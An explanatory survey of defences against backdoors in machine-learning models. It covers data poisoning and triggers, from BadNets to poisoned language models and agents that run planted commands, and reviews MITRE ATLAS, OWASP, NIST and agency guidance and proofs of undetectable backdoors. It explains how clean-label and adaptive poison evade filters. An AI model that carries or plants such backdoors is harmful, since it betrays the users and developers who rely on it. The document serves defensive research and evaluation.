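# Recommended defences against AI backdoors and the evidence behind them

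## How backdoors work and how a defence is judged

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a sticker in a photograph or a phrase in a prompt. The model otherwise behaves as its users expect, so ordinary testing rarely uncovers the backdoor. Attackers in the research literature mostly plant backdoors by data poisoning, adding or altering training examples to teach the model something the attacker wants. Some instead edit the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its answers.

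Several organisations publish frameworks that list threats and recommend measures against each. MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists both cover backdoors. Researchers have proposed and tested well over a hundred defences. Whether those tests support the recommendations depends on what the defender could see and how hard the attacker tried in each test.

### The BadNets experiment

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the standard demonstration of a backdoor. It used a neural network that finds and classifies traffic signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera. The network was trained on 8,612 images of American roads, with each sign boxed and labelled as a stop, speed limit or warning sign.

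To plant the backdoor, the researchers copied some of the training images of stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to the bottom of each sign, and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". They then trained the network on the clean and doctored images together, without changing its architecture. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels, and the network could match them all only by detecting the square. Three groups of artificial neurons in a late layer became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

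Clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, was 90.0% for an honestly trained network and 89.3% for the backdoored one, so a customer who checked only clean accuracy would have had no reason to reject the backdoored model. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, was 90.3%. Pictures of a bomb and a flower worked slightly better as triggers, at 94.2% and 93.7%. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

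Language models allow a wider range of triggers and hidden behaviour than image classifiers do. An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, but a language model writes open-ended text, so an attacker can make it produce gibberish or a slanted opinion. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the hidden behaviour is a malicious command that an AI agent runs on the user's machine. The trigger can be a rare string of characters, a topic, as in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), or a condition such as the year stated in the prompt, as in Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiment.

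### What the defender can see

In BadNets the attacker was the company that trained the model, so the customer never saw a doctored image. Other attackers have less control. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), separates three situations: the defender trains on outside data, pays an outside platform to do the training, or adopts a finished model. The table splits the third in two because what a defender can inspect in a downloaded model is very different from what they can inspect in a model behind a provider's interface.

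| Situation | Training data | Weights | Clean reference model | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker slips examples into the defender's data | Yes, including the poisoned examples | Yes | Possible, with a small trusted dataset | Yes |
| Attacker trains the model for the defender | Only the clean data the defender sent | Yes | Only if the defender can afford to train one | Yes |
| Defender downloads a finished model | Usually not | Yes | Seldom | Yes |
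| Defender queries a finished model through an interface | No | No | Seldom | Yes, sometimes only the final label |

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) points out that only a defender who collects the data is likely to have poisoned examples before the attack happens. When training is outsourced, the attacker keeps the poisoned examples. The customer could in principle train a clean model for comparison, but people outsource training because they lack the computing power or the expertise. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a similar situation for language models, in which a malicious provider fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a narrower dataset). The defender has the weights and some clean data, but doesn't know the trigger or the output it produces.

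A finished model may contain a backdoor even if no data was poisoned, and checking datasets cannot catch a backdoor of that kind. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that makes small changes to a model, without retraining, so that an agent executes the attacker's command when the trigger appears. Defenders have the least information in the setting assumed by *STEP* (2026), a defence for audio models, where they can send inputs but see only the predicted label, without a confidence score.

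People affected by the same backdoor can fall in different rows of the table because they have access to different things. Hu and colleagues poisoned text of the kind that developers scrape from the web for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. The developer has the poisoned documents, but they are mixed into a corpus of 100 billion tokens (word fragments). A company that downloads the resulting model has only the weights, and its customers see only outputs. Advice to check training data therefore helps only the developer.

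Research effort is also uneven. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading security and AI conferences. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a model after training, 33% work during training, and few work only on the data before training.

### Poison with correct labels

The doctored images in BadNets were easy to spot because their labels were wrong. Anyone who looked at a stop sign labelled "speed limit" would have been suspicious. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) showed that even a crude check can use wrong labels to find some poisoned images. The test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 of its 50,000 training images poisoned. A simple classifier trained on 1,024 trusted images ranked the whole set by how badly each label fitted its picture. About 20 of the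 100 poisoned images were among the 300 worst.

In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned example carries the label a human would give it, so checking the labels won't reveal the attack. Simply stamping the trigger on real pictures of birds and leaving the label "bird" mostly fails. The model can already recognise the birds by their shape and colour, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. Even when Turner and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class this way, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

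To fix this, they altered each picture slightly before adding the trigger, so that it still looked like a bird to a person but was hard for a model to classify. The trigger was then the easiest thing for the model to learn. With 75 such images, the attack success rate passed 50% on half of the classes. A fainter trigger needed at least 300 images. Later attackers needed less knowledge of the victim's data. In *Narcissus* (2022), the attacker had to know only some typical examples of the target class, and poisoned images amounting to 0.05% of the training set were enough.

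Attackers often cannot choose the labels. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) give the example of malware detection in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software assigns the label. They consider clean-label backdoors the more realistic threat, although these typically need more poisoned examples. According to Abad and colleagues, most defence papers still test against attacks with wrong labels. When *Checkerboard* (2026) tested a new clean-label attack against 19 defences, several failed. One defence, which repairs a model by further training, left the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 at 94.81%.

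### The measures and their traps

For a classifier, Turner and colleagues define the attack success rate as a probability:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

Here *x* is a test input with true label *y*, *T* adds the trigger, and *f* is the trained model. The condition on the right excludes inputs already in the target class, which would otherwise count as successes for the attacker even if the trigger had no effect.

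A trigger can also cause mistakes without any backdoor. In BadNets, the yellow square cut the accuracy of a network with no backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%, perhaps just by covering part of the sign. To account for this, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) runs the same triggered inputs through the backdoored model and a matching clean one, and counts only the difference as the backdoor's effect.

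A small drop in average accuracy can also conceal a much larger drop on one class. The clean accuracy of the BadNets network with the bomb trigger fell from 90.0% to 87.1% overall, but from 88.3% to 76.3% on speed-limit signs. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) warns that a repaired model can likewise keep its average accuracy while getting much worse on single classes, and that a low attack success rate after a repair does not prove that the backdoor is gone.

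When a model produces open-ended text, the tester has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and judged success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. For a second backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, they measured the share of triggered outputs that switched. They also tested whether phrases that resembled the trigger would activate the backdoor.

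Hu and colleagues report a success rate of 92.7% for their largest model, but they count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the malicious command. They reason that an attacker gets many tries and needs only one to work. By that count, a model that misbehaved on 8% of independent attempts would score about 93%, so the figure cannot be compared with a single-attempt rate like that of BadNets.

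Defences that detect rather than repair need two more measures. The detection rate is the share of poisoned items, whether examples, inputs or whole models, that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it wrongly flags. Because poisoned items are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a filter with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate runs over 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. It flags 95 poisoned images and 2,495 clean ones.

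A filter with a respectable detection rate may also leave enough poison for an attack to work. Turner and colleagues found that about 75 mislabelled images were enough for a very effective BadNets-style attack on CIFAR-10. They had spotted 20 of 100 poisoned images, so a filter that removed only those would have left the attacker with 80, although spotting even one would alert a careful defender. For language models, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the model's weights), while 100 were not. For these models, the number of poisoned documents that survive the filter matters more than the percentage it catches.

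### Four questions for any recommendation

How much the evidence for a recommended measure is worth depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Has anyone tested it on backdoors at all?
2. Did the test include an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows which defence is in use and designs the backdoor with it in mind?
3. Were the models like those now in use?
4. What did the defence cost in false alarms or lost accuracy?

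A measure can have a good record against other attacks but not against backdoors. Some data poisoning aims only to ruin a model, and Vassilev and colleagues note that developers can usually detect it by monitoring accuracy. That monitoring would not have caught the BadNets network or the largest poisoned model of Hu and colleagues, which averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for its unpoisoned counterpart.

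Most tests use small, old models. Of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, 73% relied on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. When the reviewers re-ran more than a dozen defences, only one, Metasift, scaled to ImageNet-1K, with an attack success rate of at most 1% and clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. The others failed to stop the attack or badly damaged the model. Even ImageNet classifiers are very different from today's language models, and Vassilev and colleagues say that most mitigations target image classifiers with fixed triggers.

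The drawbacks of defences are the least documented part of the evidence. About 5% of the reviewed papers report how long the defence takes to run, and most do not discuss what it does to a model that has no backdoor. The second omission is serious because defenders will mostly be treating clean models. On CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10, unpoisoned models had an average accuracy of 12.6% after Metasift, compared with 82.4% after another defence. Abad and colleagues used every defence with its default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably understated how well several of them work. But a defender who does not know whether there is an attack has little basis for tuning the settings.

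Some defences with apparently strong results have done poorly against adaptive attackers. For several years, a popular family of defences, including activation clustering, relied on the observation that the poisoned and clean examples of a class form two separate groups inside a poisoned model. Recent versions were reported to find nearly all the poison with almost no false positives across many attacks. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that the separation held for existing attacks, then designed poisoned data to blur it without any control over training. The backdoor still worked, clean accuracy barely changed, and the defences that relied on the separation did poorly.

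The many earlier successes were not independent evidence. The attacks all shared a trait that their designers had no reason to avoid, so the tests showed only that the defence worked against attacks with that trait. A defence that has stopped only known attacks therefore has weak support, although failing to stop a known attack is a clear failure. The known attacks are also old. Of the five that appear most often in the papers Abad and colleagues reviewed, the newest is from 2021. Real attackers may put in less effort than adaptive ones, and a defence that stops only the old attacks still makes them work harder. But the frameworks are public, so anyone planning a backdoor can read which defences to expect.

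Researchers considered an adaptive attacker for about 58% of the reviewed defences (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). The people who build a defence often also design the attack on it, so they have little incentive to find the strongest one. In a recent example, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested its own defence against a backdoor designed to evade it, and the defence cut the attack success rate from 99.99% to 0%. The test used CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a small image classifier, so the result is better evidence on the second question than on the third.

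## What the frameworks recommend and what they cite for it

The frameworks document attacks in much more detail than defences. Entries on data poisoning cite incidents and research papers, and MITRE grades each attack by how far it has got in practice. Entries on countermeasures often have no references, and neither MITRE nor OWASP grades countermeasures by the evidence for them. The main exception is the attack taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which names research methods and describes their limitations.

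### What ATLAS recommends against backdoors

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures against them, kept by a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. It calls the attacks techniques and the countermeasures mitigations, and short notes explain how each mitigation should help against the techniques linked to it. The July 2026 release has 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations, according to *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI. MITRE publishes a new release about once a month, so names and numbers go out of date quickly. On July 31, for example, it merged its three techniques for publishing poisoned datasets, models and agent tools into one.

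Five of the mitigations are most relevant to backdoors. Sanitize Training Data (M0007) recommends that developers detect poisoned data and remove or repair it before training, and continue to do so if the model keeps learning from new data. It also recommends a filter on incoming data and a content policy against material such as offensive language. Such a policy would not catch a backdoor trigger like a yellow square on a photograph of a stop sign. The entry doesn't name a detection method or specify how much poisoned data a filter should catch or how many false alarms are acceptable.

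Validate AI Model (M0008) recommends that developers test for backdoor triggers. It doesn't explain how to test for a trigger the defender doesn't know, and a company that has downloaded a model usually doesn't know the trigger. The entry also recommends watching for drift, a gradual change in the data or in how well the model fits it. This may reveal clumsy tampering, but a backdoor need not cause drift.

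MITRE's notes on this mitigation also vary in strength. In one, MITRE says that checking that a model ignores backdoor triggers "can help increase confidence" that nobody has poisoned it. In another, it tells users to "ensure" that the models they acquire do not respond to potential triggers, which is much harder to achieve.

Code Signing (M0013) and Verify AI Artifacts (M0014) come from ordinary software security. A digital signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. A checksum is a short number computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the number. In its note on signing, MITRE claims only that nobody has manipulated the model "after signing took place", so a model that already had a backdoor in its weights would still have a valid signature. MITRE goes further in its notes on Verify AI Artifacts, where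 it presents signature checks as a way to ensure that "unsafe AI models" do not enter the system, although a signature doesn't show how a model will behave.

The fifth, Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (M0025), means keeping a record of where a dataset came from and how it has changed. According to Vectra AI, MITRE links it to two attack techniques, poisoning training data and poisoning a model. MITRE also links both techniques to access controls and to red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

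The July 2026 release also recommends that dataset repositories inspect submissions and quarantine poisoned samples before listing them, and that model repositories check submissions for backdoors. One inspection by a repository could protect many users. But a model repository usually has only the weights, so it faces the same difficulty in detecting backdoors as the people who download from it.

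### Advice written for adversarial examples

Four more mitigations have links to backdoors, although they were evidently written for a different attack, adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. It can work on a model that nobody has tampered with, because it exploits a weakness the model picked up by accident, whereas a backdoor trigger works because somebody trained the model to respond to it. In both cases a small change to the input changes the answer, and MITRE ATLAS lists "Insert Backdoor Trigger" as one of five ways to craft adversarial data.

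Because of that filing, the four general robustness measures carry over to backdoors:

- Model Hardening (M0003) means training the model to withstand altered inputs.
- Ensembles (M0006) combine the predictions of several models.
- Input Restoration (M0010) cleans each input, for instance by compressing or denoising it.
- Adversarial Input Detection (M0015) tries to block altered inputs before they reach the model.

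The notes that link these measures to backdoor triggers are mostly copies. The general technique and all five of its variants have the same note on hardening, which is that hardened models are more robust to adversarial inputs. The note on ensembles is repeated in the same way. None of the four notes on inserting a backdoor trigger mentions poisoned data or anything else specific to backdoors.

Some of these measures may still help against backdoors. For example, compressing an image could spoil a small trigger. But evidence that a measure stops adversarial examples doesn't necessarily apply to backdoors. Adversarial training, one of the hardening methods that MITRE names, trains the model on altered inputs with the correct answers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no obvious way to include it in those inputs.

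The clearest omission is in the advice on ensembles. MITRE recommends that the models in an ensemble differ, and suggests different architectures, training procedures, features or model families, but not different training data. If every model learns from the same poisoned dataset, all of them may learn the same backdoor, and a majority vote would then return the attacker's answer.

The entry on input restoration is better than the others in that it tells defenders to test the method against adaptive adversaries who account for the preprocessing, which matches the second of the four questions for judging a defence. The entries on sanitising data and validating models do not include this instruction.

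All four titles now begin with "Predictive AI", MITRE's label for models that classify or score rather than write. The robustness measures therefore mostly don't apply to a backdoored language model, which leaves the advice on data, records and signatures, and testing.

### Attacks have grades and defences do not

The catalogue gives every technique a maturity grade. "Feasible" means researchers have shown the attack works in a research setting. "Demonstrated" means someone has carried it out on a realistic system, for instance in a red-team exercise. "Realized" means a real attacker has used it. Mitigations have no maturity grade. Their entries give a description, dates, the stage of development at which the measure applies and a broad category such as "Policy" or "Technical - AI". The catalogue therefore shows whether an attack has happened in the real world, but not whether anyone has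 stopped it with the mitigation listed beside it.

The grades also need careful reading because they cover broad techniques. MITRE ATLAS grades publishing poisoned models as Realized, but it defines the technique to include models that carry malicious code as well as models with manipulated weights. Vectra AI describes a case from May 2026 in which a popular repository on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, carried a program that stole passwords. This was ordinary malware rather than a trigger trained into a model. Training Data Poisoning is also graded Realized, and one of MITRE's cases is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. Tay had no hidden trigger either. Publishing poisoned datasets and poisoning a model directly, which are closer to the backdoors in this literature, have the lower grade of Demonstrated.

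MITRE also lists no references for Sanitize Training Data, Validate AI Model, code signing, artifact verification or the four robustness measures. The format does allow them, since the entry on guardrails for generative AI (filters around a model's inputs and outputs) cites OWASP's Top 10 and product guidance from software vendors. MITRE may have consulted research without listing it, and plenty was available, but a security team that wants to know how well data sanitising works has no reference to start from.

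### OWASP's ten measures for language models

OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for its ranking of security risks in web applications. Its equivalent ranking for language models covers poisoning and backdoors in one entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. The entry states that backdoors are hard to test for and lists ten preventive measures, only some of which address that difficulty.

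| Measure in LLM04:2025 | Bearing on backdoors |
|---|---|
| 1. Track the origins and changes of data, and verify that it is legitimate | Direct, as provenance |
| 2. Vet data vendors, and compare outputs with trusted sources | Vetting is direct. Comparing outputs helps only if a trigger happens to occur |
| 3. Limit exposure to unverified data, and filter it by anomaly detection | Direct |
| 4. Fine-tune models on data specific to their use | None claimed. The stated aim is accuracy |
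| 5. Stop the model from reaching unintended data sources | Indirect, by closing off routes for poison |
| 6. Put datasets under version control | Shows later tampering, but not poison present in the first version |
| 7. Keep user-supplied information in a separate database | Indirect, by keeping users' text out of training |
| 8. Test with red teams and "adversarial techniques, such as federated learning" | Red-teaming is direct. Federated learning is a way to train |
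| 9. Monitor training loss and behaviour, and set thresholds for odd outputs | Direct in aim, but a silent backdoor gives little to notice |
| 10. Ground answers in retrieved documents to reduce hallucination | None |

One OWASP document recommends federated learning as a defence against poisoning. This method trains one model across many organisations or devices without collecting their data in one place, mainly for the sake of privacy. But *Development-time threats*, a chapter of a separate and more technical OWASP guide called the AI Exchange, warns that federated learning creates more opportunities for poisoning, because some of the participants may be malicious.

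OWASP follows its ten measures with eleven links, none of them attached to a particular measure. Most lead to accounts of attacks, including the Tay case in ATLAS, a model that its makers altered to spread false news, and malicious files on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* paper, also among the links, did test safety training as a countermeasure and found that the hidden behaviour persisted.

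OWASP (2026) replaced this list with a new edition in early August 2026. Poisoning fell from fourth to fifth place and became LLM05:2026. The entry now also covers the subversion of fine-tuning, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide by the training company HackerDNA, is blunter than the 2025 text. It concludes from the entry that testing a model's behaviour gives only weak assurance on its own, because a trigger can lie dormant, and that the remedy for a poisoned model is to recheck the data, retrain the model or replace it.

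The new edition also uses more evidence about threats, but none of it shows which countermeasures worked. OWASP's reviewers collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. Each risk's rank is based one quarter on the incidents and three quarters on a vote among practitioners. This method is also poorly suited to backdoors, because the databases can't include backdoors that nobody has noticed. Vectra AI searched several large industry surveys and Stanford's 2026 AI Index for a figure on how often data poisoning happens, and found none.

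The 2026 edition of OWASP's list has an appendix that maps its risks to nine other frameworks. Vectra AI points out that its ATLAS mapping for poisoning covers only tactics, the broad stages of an attack. Readers looking for ATLAS's countermeasures to poisoning therefore have to find the relevant techniques and their mitigations themselves.

### The more technical advice in the AI Exchange

The AI Exchange comes much closer to naming things that researchers have tested. For filtering data, OWASP lists five approaches:

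- looking for statistical outliers
- spectral signatures, which look for examples that stand out along the main direction of variation in the model's internal activations
- activation clustering
- gradient fingerprinting, which compares how much individual examples influence retraining
- Reject on Negative Impact, which measures what each example does to the model's performance

The last of these suits sabotage better than backdoors, because a good backdoor barely affects clean accuracy.

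The guide also warns that filters may throw out rare but valid examples, and that a sophisticated attacker can make poison blend into normal data, as Qi and colleagues did against activation clustering. It advises users to test a filter on datasets with known poison before relying on it. But its references for this control are two general pages about data quality, a framework for managing data quality, and one research paper on anomaly detection. It cites no source for spectral signatures or activation clustering.

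Another control distorts the training data, by adding noise or compressing images, to try to spoil the trigger. OWASP says that users must test how well this works, but that the experiments "will not give conclusive results" because an attacker may be cleverer than the tester. The examples listed under this control include methods that work on a running model instead of its training data. One purifies adversarial examples. Another, STRIP, randomly perturbs each incoming input and flags it if the model's prediction barely changes, since a strong trigger forces the same answer whatever else changes.

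Of these guides, only the Exchange describes in detail how to clean a trained model. Fine-pruning removes neurons that seem unnecessary for the model's normal task, then retrains the model on clean data. Selective Amnesia trains the model on clean inputs with random labels so that it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. OWASP reports that the method needs as little as 0.1% of the original training data and, on MNIST, runs about 30 times faster than training from scratch. The entry includes no attack success rates from before or after treatment and doesn't mention adaptive attackers.

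OWASP's version of the ensemble is better suited to poisoning than MITRE's. The defender splits the training data at random, trains a model on each part and ignores any model whose output differs from the rest. If only a few parts contain poison, the models trained on clean data can outvote the others. OWASP adds that the approach weakens as the amount of poison grows, but it gives no figures and cites no study.

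It cites two papers on adversarial training. The title of one questions whether the method is "Really a Silver Bullet" against poisoning, so in this case at least, a reader who follows the references will find the dispute.

For supply chains, OWASP recommends an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the datasets, models and software that went into a system. It cautions that the list "blocks nothing" until an organisation builds a check that uses it, and that suppliers may give false or incomplete information. OWASP also recommends signing models, but notes that there is no agreed standard for signing all the files that make up a model. These caveats are more useful to a buyer than ATLAS's short entries on signatures.

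### Government guidance and one citation chain

Government guidance is still more general. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in many other countries issued the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in November 2023. The guidelines cover a system from design to operation. They recommend that developers secure their supply chains, document their data and models, publish hashes (which serve the same purpose as checksums) or signatures of model files, test the system before release and monitor its behaviour afterwards. All of this could help against backdoors, but the guidelines list data poisoning as only one of several threats and describe no method for finding a trigger.

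The *AI Data Security* sheet of May 2025, from the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and partner agencies abroad, describes two ways to poison data collected from the web, which Vectra AI summarises. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys an expired domain that a dataset's index still points to, so people who download the dataset later receive the attacker's content. In frontrunning, the attacker changes a crowd-sourced page just before someone takes a snapshot of it.

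Hashes work well against split-view poisoning, because if the dataset's maker records a hash of each file at the start, a file substituted later won't match. Hashes don't stop frontrunning, because the poison is already in the snapshot when the maker computes the hash. Joint guidance from March 2026 covers the wider AI supply chain, with models and software as well as data.

The 2025 sheet also recommends adding more training data so that clean examples outweigh poisoned ones, citing the OWASP AI Exchange. According to OWASP, extra clean data makes training more robust as long as the poisoned examples are few. The aim is for the model to "forget" the poisoned examples, but OWASP warns that it may forget some harmless ones too.

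The entry cites no experiment. Its only reference is to OpenCRE, a catalogue that links security standards to one another. Several national security agencies therefore base their advice on a community guide that relies on a plausible-sounding argument.

Souly and colleagues have since tested the idea behind that argument. In their experiments, larger language models trained on far more clean text than smaller ones, but needed no more poisoned documents to acquire a backdoor. Outnumbering the poisoned documents with clean ones therefore did not prevent that kind of backdoor. The finding dates from October 2025, so the agencies could not have known of it in May. But when a recommendation has no experiment behind it, readers also can't tell when new evidence has overturned it.

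### NIST names the methods and their limits

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues reads more like a research survey, grouping defences against backdoors by how they work and citing the papers behind each group. For cleaning training data, it names methods such as activation clustering. For finished models, it describes trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that acts as a trigger, and cites Neural Cleanse as the first system to do this. It also covers tools that inspect a model for signs of tampering, and repairs by pruning or further training. The last group is certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change the model's output.

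Vassilev and colleagues describe the methods' limits alongside the methods themselves. They report that spectral signatures and activation clustering both failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. Trigger inversion and model inspection generally assume that the trigger is a fixed pattern, such as a sticker in one corner, so they may struggle with a trigger that is a property of the whole input, such as its topic or style.

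Some detectors are themselves models trained to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Building one may require training thousands of example models first, which is feasible for small image classifiers but hard to imagine for large language models. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that more research is needed on defences that avoid these drawbacks.

OWASP's Exchange lists the NIST taxonomy among its references on data poisoning, but the reference leads to NIST's section on targeted poisoning, not its separate section on backdoors. OWASP uses "targeted poisoning" as another name for backdoors, while NIST uses it for a different attack, which changes the model's answer on particular inputs without any trigger.

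### Why the wording is general

Frameworks have good reasons to avoid naming methods. One is that methods go out of date quickly. If a framework had required activation clustering in 2021, the requirement would have been out of date a year later, when Qi and colleagues could get round it. "Detect and remove poisoned data" remains sound advice whichever detector is currently best. Organisations take years to build guidance into contracts and audits, so they would struggle to keep up if MITRE issued a new list of algorithms every month.

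The same guidance also has to work for very different readers, such as a laboratory that trains on text from the web, a hospital that buys an image classifier and a firm that queries somebody else's model through an interface. The hospital cannot use a method that needs the training data. If the guidance names the goal, each reader can choose a method that suits the access they have.

The frameworks also expect defenders to combine several measures, so no single one has to be reliable. Provenance narrows the list of people who could have planted a backdoor, a filter may catch carelessly poisoned data, and tests may catch some of the rest. In a passage that Invicti quotes, the leaders of OWASP's 2026 project go further and advise developers to stop trying to build a model "that cannot be fooled" and to design the system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. A company that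 takes this advice might require a person's approval before an AI agent can delete files, which would limit the damage from a backdoor even if nobody found it.

These arguments justify general wording, but they don't explain why the evidence is missing. MITRE already maintains a three-step scale for attacks and updates it as incidents occur. It could keep Sanitize Training Data as it is and still record whether anyone has tested such filters on backdoors, which kinds of model they used, and whether the tests included adaptive attackers. The AI Exchange shows that a framework can name several methods as examples without requiring any of them.

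Defenders also need evidence of what each layer misses to choose layers that complement each other, because two filters that look for the same sign of poison may fail together. Generally worded recommendations are also easy to meet with weak testing. A company that tries twenty suspicious phrases on a language model has tested for backdoor triggers, and an auditor couldn't tell from the entry on validating models that this is too little.

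The recommendations fall into six families, which differ in what the defender must be able to see and in what research is relevant to them. Some measures combine several ideas and could fit in more than one row.

| Family | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP | Government agencies, including NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance and integrity | Code Signing, Verify AI Artifacts, Maintain AI Dataset Provenance | Track data origins, vet vendors, version datasets, keep a bill of materials | Document data and models, publish hashes and signatures |
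| Data filtering | Sanitize Training Data | Outlier detection, spectral signatures, activation clustering | Cleaning of training data, with stated limits (NIST) |
| Model testing | Validate AI Model, AI Red Team | Red-team campaigns, analysis of the model's behaviour | Testing before release, trigger inversion and model inspection (NIST) |
| Hardening and ensembles | Predictive AI Model Hardening, Predictive AI Ensembles | Adversarial training, distorted or additional training data, models trained on separate parts of the data | More training data (2025 sheet), certified defences (NIST) |
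| Run-time monitoring | Predictive AI Adversarial Input Detection, Predictive AI Input Restoration | Thresholds for odd outputs, STRIP | Monitoring of behaviour after release |
| Removal | None among the mitigations linked to poisoned data or models | Fine-pruning, Selective Amnesia | Pruning and further training (NIST) |

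## What proofs say about detecting, removing and outvoting backdoors

MITRE's advice is to "ensure" that acquired models ignore triggers, but experiments cannot guarantee this because they cover only the attacks that somebody tried. A proof can cover every attack of a given kind if its assumptions hold. Theorists have proved that some backdoors are undetectable, that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, and that one kind of ensemble withstands a limited amount of poisoned data.

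### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. The key lets the company find a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, that makes the model approve the loan.

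Their definition of "undetectable" compares two ways of training. Honest training produces a model *h*, and backdoored training produces a model *h̃* along with the key. The bank may run any test *A* that finishes in a feasible time and outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if every such test satisfies

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\right| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

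*n* is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key, and negl(*n*) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in *n*. So the test flags clean models almost exactly as often as backdoored ones. A test with unlimited computing time might still tell them apart, just as it would break most encryption.

In the black-box version of the result, the bank can only query the model. The company adds a digital signature check that treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer that the attacker wrote into the message. Otherwise it answers as before. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so the bank could send queries for years without hitting one. The method works on any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Cryptographic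 Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) tried it on image classifiers and found that it worked but required a lot of computation. Someone who inspected the weights might notice the signature check but still couldn't work out an input that passes it.

In the white-box version, the bank has all the weights and the training data but still cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights. For one of them, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The weights it draws look random but have a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction, and adding that direction to any input reverses the model's answer. Anyone who could distinguish these weights from untampered ones could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe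 to be hard even for quantum computers. The other network relies on a different hard problem, finding a sparse signal hidden in noisy data. A complete record of the data and the training code would therefore not reveal such a backdoor unless it also showed where the random numbers came from.

These networks are far simpler than the models companies use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pre-trained models do not have. Scrambling the whole program can hide a backdoor in any network, but this remains impractical. The gap between these results and the models companies use is narrowing, though. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends white-box undetectability to networks with many layers, and its guarantee holds however much computing power the defender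 has. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* applies the cryptographic approach to pre-trained image classifiers.

No test of a finished model from an untrusted trainer can prove that it has no backdoor, so no such test can justify MITRE's word "ensure". MITRE's weaker claim for these tests is still reasonable, because many real backdoors will be much cruder than the ones in these proofs, and a test may find them.

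### Why data poisoners have less power

All of these constructions require the attacker to control the training procedure or the weights. Someone who only slips examples into a dataset controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably be detectable, because filters based on spectral signatures had detected it before. They did not prove this, and the adaptive poison that Qi and colleagues designed the same year weakened the case for it.

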